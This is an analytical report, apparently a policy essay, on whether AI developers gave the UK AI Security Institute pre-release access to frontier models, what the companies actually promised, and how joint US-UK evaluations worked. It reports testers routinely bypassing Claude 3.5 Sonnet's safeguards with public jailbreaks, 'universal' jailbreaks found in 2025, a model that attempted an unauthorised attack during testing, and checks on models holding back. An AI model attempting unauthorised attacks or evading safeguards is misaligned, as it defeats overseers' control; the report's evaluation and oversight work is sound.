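Marc Warner is the chief executive of Faculty AI, the firm that worked on the safeguards exercise. In a February interview with the Guardian, which Faculty AI has republished, he praised the institute's start and said he had never seen anything in government move so fast. But he worried that it would end up "on the hook" for checking every model, with a growing backlog. He wanted it to set standards for "red teaming", in which specialists imitate people trying to misuse a model, so that other governments and companies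 could do the testing themselves.

His company, Faculty AI, had a financial interest in the question. Its contracts with the institute included red teaming, which tests whether people can get models to break their own safety rules. If many more governments and companies had to meet a standard for red teaming, a firm that sells it could expect more customers. That is a reason for caution about his advice, but his factual claim was correct. The institute said in the same month that it did not have the capacity to evaluate all released models.

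But it had never needed to. The June pledge covered three companies and the Bletchley testing agreement covered ten, and the institute had already said it would choose only the most advanced models. Even in 2026, CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* counts only four companies with agreements on access before release: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Standards would also have taken time to write. The governments at Bletchley planned to develop shared ones "in due course", and would have learned what to put in them largely by testing models.

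### Requests for terms and reasons to withhold a model

Most of what the companies wanted was compatible with the pledge. The institute could have given them a range of dates, a named contact for findings and a definition of a serious fault, and still tested every model it chose before launch. It should have offered these sooner. Developers had agreed to let a new public body examine valuable and secret products, but in February 2024 it could not tell them how long they would have to wait.

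Meeting other demands would have left little of the pledge. If developers had received the questions in advance, the tests would have measured how well they had prepared. If the institute had promised to finish before launch, a company could have made the tests as short as it liked by handing over the model late. And if companies had been allowed to wait until every term was settled, they could have waited for years, because the institute was still working out its thresholds long after it began testing.

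When the Financial Times reported the complaints, it also reported that the institute was already testing unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra, even though these terms were still unsettled.

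## The government's case that voluntary access worked

The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, presented his Budget on 6 March 2024, the month before Politico's report. According to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024), he used it to confirm that the institute had conducted "the world's first evaluations by any government of frontier AI models", both before and after release.

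Ministers and officials have continued to argue that Britain got access no other government had by asking developers for their models instead of compelling them. They also thought compulsion had drawbacks. In May 2024, Ian Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation".

Whether they are right depends on which models the institute received and when. The government declines to publish a list, so anyone who wants one has to compile it from system cards, the institute's publications and press reports.

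### Google DeepMind

Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, and said it was discussing with the institute how to test Ultra, the most powerful version. By February the institute had access to Ultra, which was still unreleased, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of the Financial Times story about the companies' complaints. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes "independent external groups" who spent several weeks testing a December 2023 version of Ultra. This is consistent with the institute having had access but does not confirm it.

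Ultra was probably the whole basis for the "before release" half of Hunt's claim, which Hogarth's May report ties to a single model.

Google told TIME that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. According to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's outside testing programme focuses on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. When Google wrote the report, no outside group in the programme had tested the smaller Flash models.

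The evidence that Google DeepMind gave the institute access to Gemini 3 before its release in November 2025 is a parliamentary question. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asking about other companies' models assumed that Google DeepMind had done so, and the minister neither confirmed nor denied it. Google DeepMind (2025) named three outside firms that had tested Gemini 3 but ended the list with "and more", so the institute's absence from it is little evidence that the institute lacked access.

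### Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude 3 reportedly without a British test, but three months later it gave the institute its next model. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* records that in 2024 the institute tested a "near-final" version before deployment and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic's own rules did not require its full set of safety tests, because the model was not enough of an advance. The company wrote that regular testing before release was still important, and a voluntary system depends on companies taking that view.

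Hersey (2024) called this "a rare move" in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*. Hersey also reported that the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind by then. This gives some support to Politico's claim that OpenAI, which had released GPT-4o in May, had not provided access.

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. This time the British and American institutes both tested the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch, according to NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute.

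The record is less complete after that. A list of AISI publications includes a November 2025 article on tests of three Claude models. It describes Opus 4.5 as a "pre-release snapshot", but gives no timing for the other two, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 the institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. It also investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack the testers had not authorised. The institute therefore had access to both models, but the list does not show whether it had access before their release.

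There is some indirect evidence that voluntary access worked. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, drew on the Financial Times and described that September release as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. If so, the institute must have had both earlier Mythos models in advance, but it must also have had Claude 3, which contradicts Politico's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* makes the broader claim that no developer had ever kept a major model from the institute before launch. Google's own account of Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicts that. Both claims are therefore weak evidence about access to any earlier model.

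### OpenAI

The institute published its first pre-deployment evaluation of an OpenAI model in December 2024, eighteen months after Sunak named the company in his speech. The model was o1, released on 5 December. As with the upgraded Sonnet, NIST reports that both institutes had access to it for a limited period and shared their findings with OpenAI before release.

In 2025 the institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their defences against biological misuse. Its director, Adam Beaumont, describes this work in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) but doesn't name the models, so it is unclear from his account whether the institute had access to GPT-5 before its release that August. The institute published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, but the summary doesn't include the date testers first had access to the model.

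OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. Jones reports that the institute tested it that week, so the testing may have taken place before or after the launch.

### Other developers and recent releases

The Bletchley testing agreement also covered Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others, but all known pre-release tests involved the three companies Sunak named in June. In January 2026, the government would not say whether Meta or xAI had given access. In May 2026, Microsoft and the institute began a collaboration that includes evaluating high-risk capabilities.

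The Trump administration's reversal in October 2026 left American developers free to share new models with Britain again, The Straits Times reported. Kanishka Narayan, now AI minister, said the institute would keep its access before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Neither report shows that a developer has since shared a particular model. As of 26 October, the institute had published no evaluation of a model released after the reversal.

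| Model | Release | Did the institute have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Early 2024 | Yes | Financial Times and Politico |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Reportedly not | Politico |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Apparently not | Hersey |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | Yes | NIST |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Yes | NIST |
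| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No | Google, speaking to TIME |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Unclear | AISI tested it but gives no timing |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Unclear | Beaumont names no OpenAI model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Unclear | AISI tested it but gives no timing |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Probably | Parliamentary question |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | AISI |
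| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Unclear | AISI tested it but gives no timing |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Unclear | AISI tested it but gives no timing |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Unclear | AISI tested it but gives no timing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Reportedly not | Financial Times, cited by Jones |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Unclear | Jones reports a test in the week of release |
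| Releases after the October reversal | From 11 October 2026 | Unknown | Stan reports only a general assurance |

The institute had access to five of the 17 named models before release, and probably to a sixth. It seems not to have had early access to four, and the other seven are unclear. Developers' system cards may show whether it had early access to some of those seven, so five is a minimum.

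### The official totals

The government prefers to cite a single figure, the number of models tested. In November 2024, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that it had tested 16 models in its first year, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that took part. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* raised the figure to more than 30 in December 2025. The science department's annual report for the year to March 2026 repeated that figure and also reported access agreements with "the major frontier developers" and a technical staff of over 100 (DSIT, 2026). Testing may have continued between the two reports, since "more than 30" could mean 31 models or 39.

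These totals do not show how many models the institute tested before release. Ilott and Leung wrote that it also regularly evaluated models already available to the public. A few weeks earlier, the institute had mentioned only "several pre-deployment tests", alongside published results for four models from major companies. When the figure of 16 came out, the only known tests before release were of Gemini Ultra, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps o1, which launched three weeks later. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers shared anything in advance for the other models, of which there are at least 12.

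The later total is even weaker evidence of cooperation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 onwards, but the institute did not exist until November 2023. The report also covers some open-source models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's help.

The larger omission is refusals, since ministers have published neither how many requests the institute made nor how many developers refused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the institute tests ten models before release and another 20 once they are public. Developers may have agreed to all ten of its requests for early access, or they may have refused ten of 20 requests, and the institute tested those models after release. The total is 30 in both cases, so it doesn't show how often developers refused.

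Officials have a reason for some of this secrecy. Ilott and Leung explained that results often contain sensitive material, and the government should not publish instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon. That justifies withholding results, but not the names of the models. In May 2024 the institute would not even say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. A company might not want a rival to learn about an unreleased model, but that concern mostly disappears once the model is on sale.

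### Why officials thought companies cooperated

Officials usually said that companies cooperated because the institute was good at its job. Beaumont wrote that developers kept working with it because its evaluations were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". A year earlier, officials had said that companies came forward because the institute was "world leading", according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024).

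This argument has some merit. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Leung had come from OpenAI. Hogarth counted a combined 168 years of frontier AI experience among the institute's staff by January 2024. A developer's engineers would have been dealing with people who understood their work, some of them former colleagues.

Good researchers also join the AI Security Institute partly for its access to models, and companies grant that access partly because of the researchers' skill. The institute tells job applicants that they will have "priority access to top models", which is close to the wording of the June pledge. If developers stopped sharing, the institute would find it harder to recruit the people who make sharing worthwhile.

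The institute could also offer knowledge that companies lacked. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Developers can hire biologists and hackers, but they cannot easily get a government's secret information about weapons or hostile states.

Beaumont reported that the work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on a wide range of forbidden requests. In UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), Narayan said the aim was to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". A company would normally pay a security firm for this kind of help.

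Finally, a company risked little by taking part, because the institute could neither fine it nor block a launch. Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed a model as safe. A developer's lawyers would be far more cautious about handing an unreleased model to a regulator that could use the results against the company. This is probably the best argument for the voluntary approach, whose drawback is that the public cannot tell from a company's participation whether its model did well.

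All of this comes from officials explaining their own success, and they gave much of the credit to the institute's quality. Companies may also have cooperated in the hope of avoiding or influencing legislation. When access was becoming more regular in late 2024, the Labour government was already planning to give the institute a legal basis. The public record doesn't show how much cooperation came from goodwill and how much from the prospect of a law.

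The institute's leaders also considered the voluntary arrangement insufficient. In the same article that celebrated the first 16 models, Ilott and Leung called the planned law "a critical step" towards the "power and independence" they needed. According to Hersey, officials also expected legislation to make it easier to work with more companies.

### How far the record supports the government

The claim that Britain had access no other government had was true for a time. The institute tested Gemini Ultra in early 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer. The American institute received only the British results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by October it was testing alongside the British. This makes Britain's achievement less exceptional, though it supports the case for voluntary cooperation because the American institute also got its access by agreement. By September 2026, Anthropic was providing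 Mythos 5.1 to American organisations but not to the British institute.

Later testing also countered some of the pessimism of April 2024, when Politico's story could have led readers to conclude that voluntary testing was finished. Within eight months, Anthropic had given the institute two models before release and OpenAI had given it one, though neither was legally required to. In two of those three cases, both governments involved had delivered their findings before the launch.

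The government cannot show that access was reliable. Google provided Gemini Ultra in advance but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic provided Opus 4.5 in advance but reportedly not Mythos 5.1, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second Anthropic model withheld within a month. Both companies' earlier cooperation did not guarantee access to their next models, and a release that testers missed could be the one that most needed testing.

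Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri (2026) reach a similar view in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a mostly admiring assessment. They call the institute "highly effective" but warn that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. The interruption that autumn lasted only 17 days, but neither the institute nor the developers had started it, and skilled testing could not have prevented it.

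Ministers could strengthen their case considerably by publishing when the institute first had access to each major model already on sale, which would reveal no test questions or weaknesses. Instead, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

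## What the companies had actually promised

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, reportedly without a British test. Whether this broke a promise depends on how one reads the 2023 statements, which have three plausible readings.

- On the strict reading, the companies promised the government every major model before release. Anthropic then broke its word with Claude 3, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.
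- On the flexible reading, they promised some form of early or preferential access, and kept the choice of model, date and method for themselves. A company that had let British researchers test one model on special terms could release the next without them.
- On the aspirational reading, they expressed goodwill and promised nothing definite, so no release could break the promise.

Critics have mostly assumed the strict reading.

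### "Early or priority access to models"

Sunak's wording was "early or priority" access, so a company could keep the pledge by giving priority access alone. Early access to a commercial product most naturally means access before its release, but priority access need not depend on the release date. A developer can give a government priority on a model that has been on sale for a year by lifting the usage limits, lending the government engineers or switching off the safeguards.

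Sunak also did not say "all" or "new" before "models", but journalists soon added "new". Hersey (2023), in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*, reported on the day of the speech that the companies would share early versions of new models. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, wrote of early access to "new foundation models". Neither used the word "priority" in the opening of the story. Adding "new" was a reasonable guess at what Sunak meant, but it brought a vague sentence much closer to the strict reading.

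Sunak said the access was for research and better evaluations, and both purposes fit older models as well as new ones. Someone designing a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack can try the test on last year's model, which is probably the sensible place to start. Sunak did not say that the taskforce would check models before their public release. If he had, the strict reading would be hard to avoid.

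Over the summer, officials began to describe the pledge in terms of depth. Viscount Camrose, then a science minister, told the House of Lords in September that the three companies had committed to "deep access", in an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. Depth is separate from timing, since researchers could get extensive access to an old model or only a chat window for a new one. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's report from the same month, Ian Hogarth wrote that ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems "before release", but he described the companies' commitment to the government only as "deep model access".

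TIME's phrase "prerelease access", however, suggests that the three chief executives may have agreed to more in private than Sunak announced. Sunak would also have had less reason to promote a pledge that covered only models already open to the public. But the technical details were still unsettled, so the understanding might not have extended to every future model.

Sunak was speaking to investors about a promise the companies had made, and he gained by making it sound substantial. He presumably did not invent wording that officials had negotiated with the companies, but the companies' own written statements are better evidence of what they thought they were obliged to do.

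### What the companies wrote before and after Bletchley

Before the summit the government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, and it collected the replies on 27 October 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas it asked about, including outside evaluation and sharing information with governments. The replies were an obvious place for a company to mention a promise to give Britain access to every new model before release, if it believed it had made one.

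Google DeepMind (2023) came closest to promising priority access. It listed "structured model access for selected researchers" among the things it was working on with the taskforce. Structured access means outsiders use a model through a channel the developer controls, without receiving the weights. Elsewhere in the reply, the company said it was giving outside testers structured access to "one of our leading models". Neither passage covers every model or sets a time for access relative to release. The company also wrote that it had "committed publicly with the US government" that July to a set of safety measures, but it described itself as "collaborating" with the British taskforce.

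OpenAI (2023) described its outside testing in some detail. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, external experts tested whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks. The company also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, to check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI was therefore willing to publicise early access it had given, but its policy, written as an update for the British summit, does not mention access for the British government.

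Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* consists of nine answers, which the company had also sent in a letter on 5 October. The answer on testing, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, names the Alignment Research Center and a Stanford benchmarking project as outside evaluators, and mentions an unnamed contractor who looked for misuse relevant to national security. It does not list the taskforce as an evaluator, although Anthropic argued that democratic governments should play a larger part in testing and wanted more money for NIST.

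These omissions are only moderate evidence. The government had asked about general policies, and a company might have thought its arrangement with the taskforce was confidential, or too new to write about. But if all three had promised to hand over every model, it is odd that none took credit for it in these passages, since they wrote the documents to look responsible.

Three days after the summit, Anthropic published *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), in which it reported that experts now at the UK institute "have already been working to privately test out frontier AI models" from Anthropic and other developers. It called this the most technically sophisticated work it had done with any government and said it hoped to do more of it. It did not say whether the models were unreleased.

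This fits the flexible reading well. Within five months of Sunak's speech, British researchers had private access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic described the arrangement as a welcome collaboration, which suggested it had chosen to take part. The access makes the aspirational reading seem less plausible, although a company can do more than it promised.

### The Bletchley statement and its retellings

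The Bletchley testing agreement supports the strict reading in one respect, because it refers explicitly to testing before deployment. According to the UK government's text, the participants, including the companies, "highlighted the mutual benefit" of working together on outside evaluation before models are deployed. The companies had therefore endorsed the principle and could not fairly treat it later as someone else's idea.

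The statement endorsed a principle, using the verbs "recognised" and "acknowledged", but no company promised in it to give a model to a government. Even the role it set out for Britain mainly concerned models developed there, which meant Google DeepMind's.

Officials described this fairly carefully. In its press release, the UK government wrote that the participants had agreed that governments "have a role" in seeing that external testing occurs. Matt Clifford, in a post that Infosecurity Magazine reproduced, announced an agreement on "the role of government in pre-deployment testing". The magazine's own account was stronger, stating that companies had agreed to deepen access to "their future AI models before they go public". Sunak had spoken of deepening access, but the magazine added the words about future models and release.

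In a February 2024 report, Hogarth described the companies' promise in two ways. Near the top, he wrote that they had agreed "to work with governments to test" their next models, which would allow a developer to do most of the testing itself. Further down, he wrote that they had agreed that "governments should test their models" before release, which comes much closer to giving governments a right to test each model. A reader who saw only the second version would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic broke its promise a month later.

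The same report quotes company leaders on the new institute. Sam Altman thought it was "poised to make important contributions" to the science of measuring risk, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was "committed to supporting the new Institute". Neither offered the institute a model in those remarks.

### The forum dispute of 2024

After Politico reported that most developers had not given access, people on online AI safety forums began accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their commitments. One participant asked for concrete evidence that the companies had made any. He had found only an ambiguous statement from Sunak, who had reason to exaggerate his success. He then tracked down the Bletchley statement, which none of the news stories he had read linked to, and found no commitment in it to submit future models to the institute.

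He also argued that public pressure on a company works only if the company can avoid it by keeping its promises. If critics attack a company over promises it never made, it gains less by keeping the ones it did make. He added that he was not excusing companies that deliberately left their commitments vague.

The best reply came from a participant who remembered hearing from many people in AI policy, including some at the institute, that the companies had made such commitments. He accepted that this might have been a miscommunication, but he thought the companies must have known that officials believed it and so had a responsibility to correct the record. In his view, a company behaves badly if it lets a government keep believing in a promise and later points out that it never technically made one, even if it has not broken its word. Commenters on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter also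 noticed that none of the companies had denied the commitment to Politico.

Participants offered two other explanations for the companies' silence. The companies were still negotiating with the institute over what they would commit to, and contradicting the prime minister in public would have been a poor way to negotiate. It would also have been hard to deny the promise without making Sunak look foolish. One participant reported hearing privately from people at the institute and at one of the companies that Politico was wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing unreleased models. This second-hand, anonymous account concerns what the companies delivered, so it doesn't settle what they had promised.

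The sceptic was right about the documents, but his opponent was right that the companies were partly responsible for the misunderstanding, if it was one. They had shared a stage with Sunak at Bletchley and benefited from looking cooperative. Any of them could have published a short explanation of what it had and had not agreed to, without accusing anyone. Jack Clark's remark to Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea" is about as close as any of them came, and it does not sound like a description of an obligation, though it does not deny one either.

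### The Seoul commitments and the 2025 memorandums

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers endorsed a published text in their own names. OpenAI announced that it and other companies had "agreed upon" the commitments that day. Such an endorsement is a much firmer basis for criticism than a line in a prime minister's speech. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

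The commitments are voluntary and don't require a company to give a government access to a model. A developer could satisfy the part about external evaluations by hiring a private testing firm. Companies also commit to explain "how, if at all," governments take part, which allows them to answer that governments take no part. It would be odd for companies to accept that wording if they thought they had promised governments every model six months earlier. However, sixteen companies signed at Seoul and only ten had been at Bletchley, so the drafters may have chosen the wording to suit the newcomers.

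In 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies Sunak had named. The memoranda deal largely with economic growth, science and public services, and all are expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, published in February 2025, the two sides agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute. The memorandum does not mention testing before release or any access to models, so it leaves open what the collaboration involves. Anthropic therefore did not breach it when, as The Next Web reported, the company released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without a British test.

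OpenAI's terms, published in July, are looser still. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says that cooperation on risk "may include" an expanded partnership with the institute and a new programme for sharing technical information. Information about a model is less than access to it, and the memorandum again doesn't mention timing. It may not be the only arrangement between OpenAI and the government, however. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes its work with the American and British testing bodies, says the company was among the first to enter into voluntary agreements.

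Google DeepMind promised the most. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December and lasting 36 months, the company provides the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models". Of the later texts, this comes closest to the June pledge, though it omits the word "early". The memorandum does not define "priority", but it also uses the word in promising British scientists "priority access" to the company's latest scientific tools, such as AlphaGenome. There it seems to mean getting the tools ahead of most other users, which is unrelated to safety testing before a launch. If it means the same for the institute, Google DeepMind could hand over a model on the day of release, or a week later, and still comply.

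The company's announcement is no more specific about dates. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". That is true of Gemini Ultra, which the institute had before release, and could also be true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it received afterwards. They also described a separate research memorandum under which the company would share access to "proprietary models, data and ideas".

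### The flexible reading and the documents that could overturn it

The flexible reading fits the published texts best. The pledge of "early or priority access to models" was more specific than an expression of goodwill, because a company that gave the taskforce only what ordinary customers had would have broken it. The strict reading depends on words that journalists and officials added later. The Bletchley summit established a shared principle that models should be tested before release. This made it harder for a company to justify skipping a test, but it did not turn the June pledge into a promise about each model.

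On this reading, Anthropic did not break the June pledge by releasing Claude 3, because it had already let British researchers test its models privately. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because the institute is not known to have tested any unreleased OpenAI model before o1, in December 2024. OpenAI may have given the government special access to its released models before then, which would count as "priority". If it did not, it was very late in keeping the pledge, even on the loosest meaningful reading.

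Private papers could change this account, especially the messages in which Downing Street and the three companies negotiated the wording in May and June 2023. If an executive wrote that Britain would see each new model before launch, then the strict reading is right and Sunak merely worded it badly. But a company's lawyer may have asked for "or priority" to avoid promising that. Notes from the closed session at Bletchley might also show that company leaders verbally agreed to more than the chair's statement records.

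The access agreements that the institute has since made with developers would show what the companies owed once they had signed, but probably little about what the companies meant in 2023. All three memorandums are "without prejudice" to any binding agreements. This standard legal phrase protects such agreements if they exist, but does not show that they do. If Anthropic had signed a binding agreement to provide each model before release, withholding Mythos 5.1 would have breached the contract, even though it broke none of the published promises.

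## Whether the tests came early enough and went deep enough to matter

A developer could keep the June pledge by giving the institute a new model two days before launch, through the same chat window customers would use. The testers would learn something, but they could easily miss the model's dangers, and the developer's engineers would have no time to fix any problems the testers found. How useful access is depends on its terms, which companies and the government seldom publish in full.

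### The terms of access

Five terms of access matter most: how long testers have before launch, which version of the model they get, whether they can switch off its safeguards, how much they can see besides its answers, and what they may publish afterwards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says testers often get much less. It argues that with three weeks or less, they can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. By the institute's own estimates, that is enough time to run its quickest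 automated tests, but perhaps not to check the results and write them up.

Sonnet 4.5 does not seem to have been an exception. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a 2026 review of Anthropic's second major release after Sonnet 4.5, says that outside testers got "only days" and that this was too little.

Testers get more time if they start on an unfinished model, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the model could change significantly even in the last 20 business days before release.

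Testers need a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without refusal training, to learn what the model is capable of, and the institute had asked for this. They also need the finished product, with every safeguard switched on, to learn how easily a criminal could get at those abilities. One critic suspected that in June 2024 the institute had no helpful-only version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the institute probably got only very shallow access to that model, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a guess, though a reasonable one.

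Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read this "chain of thought" can better tell whether a model failed at a task or held back. Charnock and colleagues class reading it as black-box access, along with using helpful-only versions and switching off filters, because the testers still see only what the model produces. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which lets testers measure its abilities more precisely with fewer runs. White-box access lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings. It gives the most accurate results but also carries the greatest risk of leaking a company's secrets.

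The institute had little of this deeper access in its early tests. Geoffrey Irving told TIME in January 2025 that some experiments could probably be done only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute then had. He did not rule out asking for the weights again.

Good terms in one respect only partly make up for bad terms in another. A company that can give testers only a week could help them by sharing its own results, so that they know where to look. But sending them a thousand pages would help little, because they wouldn't have time to read them.

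Outsiders can judge the tests only if the testers are free to publish their results, though this freedom doesn't affect what the testers find. The institute withholds sensitive results, so the public knows most about the tests whose findings were safe to publish.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

On 19 November 2024, the institute published its first report on a model it had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ran the tests jointly with the US AI Safety Institute. A report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are out of date, but the two reports are still the fullest public account of how such a test worked.

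In both cases the two institutes ran separate tests and compared their findings. Staff first tried the model on practice tasks and checked the results for problems that might have lowered its performance, such as a confusing prompt. They corrected these, then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. It was given a task and software tools, proposed an action, received the result and tried again until it succeeded or ran out of steps.

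US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The two institutes compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* adds the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison and does not cover safeguards.

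| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

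(The o1 figure for apprentice-level hacking comes from the full technical report. The published summary gives 36%.)

Small differences in the table mean very little. On the 40 hacking challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error on Sonnet's score is about seven percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two models. Readers also can't safely compare scores between the two reports. The testers had used all of o1's comparison models in the November exercise, but the best of them scored 58% on general reasoning in December, while the highest score in November was 47%. Either the testers had changed the tasks or their software, or they had left a model out of that test the first time.

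Only the American institute published its biology results for the upgraded Sonnet and o1; the British institute withheld its own. The American tests used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on every set of questions except one about reading tables in research papers. With specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing the model alone would therefore have missed an ability that a user with the right software could have had from the first day. The Americans reached similar conclusions about o1, with help from specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

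The most worrying result was that testers could get past Sonnet's safeguards. The Americans did so in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, and the British found that people could "routinely" circumvent the version of the safeguards they tested. The testers said this was consistent with research on other AI systems, and that a company may have other protections against misuse.

Anthropic had the initial findings before the launch, but neither it nor the institutes have said whether the company changed anything in response. Launching was probably defensible. The model beat its rivals on most of the tests in the table, but it was not clearly better at hacking, and in biology it was mostly comparable to them and worse than an expert. So someone who broke its safeguards would have gained little that other models did not already offer. The same result on safeguards for a model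 with expert knowledge of pathogens would have been a strong reason to wait.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned against reading the results as showing whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities for a limited period, and they expected users to find ways to get more out of the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. They had also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to have a human do it, so a determined user with a larger budget might have got further.

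Testers of o1 had a harder problem, because the version OpenAI gave them had trouble using tools and formatting its output, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The report says this version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, found that problems remained, and ran it again.

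o1 scored 50% on software engineering, for instance, against 67% for the best comparison model. It may have been worse at the work, or it may have known what to do and failed to use the tools properly, in which case the released version could have done much better. US AISI and UK AISI said that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests, and that they made no claims about other versions of o1. The public, of course, was going to use another version.

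The test did show that o1 had some new abilities, because o1 solved every hacking challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them could. High scores on an early version are much more informative than low ones, since a fault can hide an ability but can't easily create one.

The testers' findings had no formal role in OpenAI's decision to launch o1. OpenAI (2024) stated in the o1 system card that it could deploy only models that it had itself rated "medium" risk or lower after adding its protections. The findings could influence the company, but it had not committed to any response to them.

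### Safeguard testing with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

In January 2025, TIME judged that the institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. The best evidence that it could do so came that September, when OpenAI and Anthropic described months of work.

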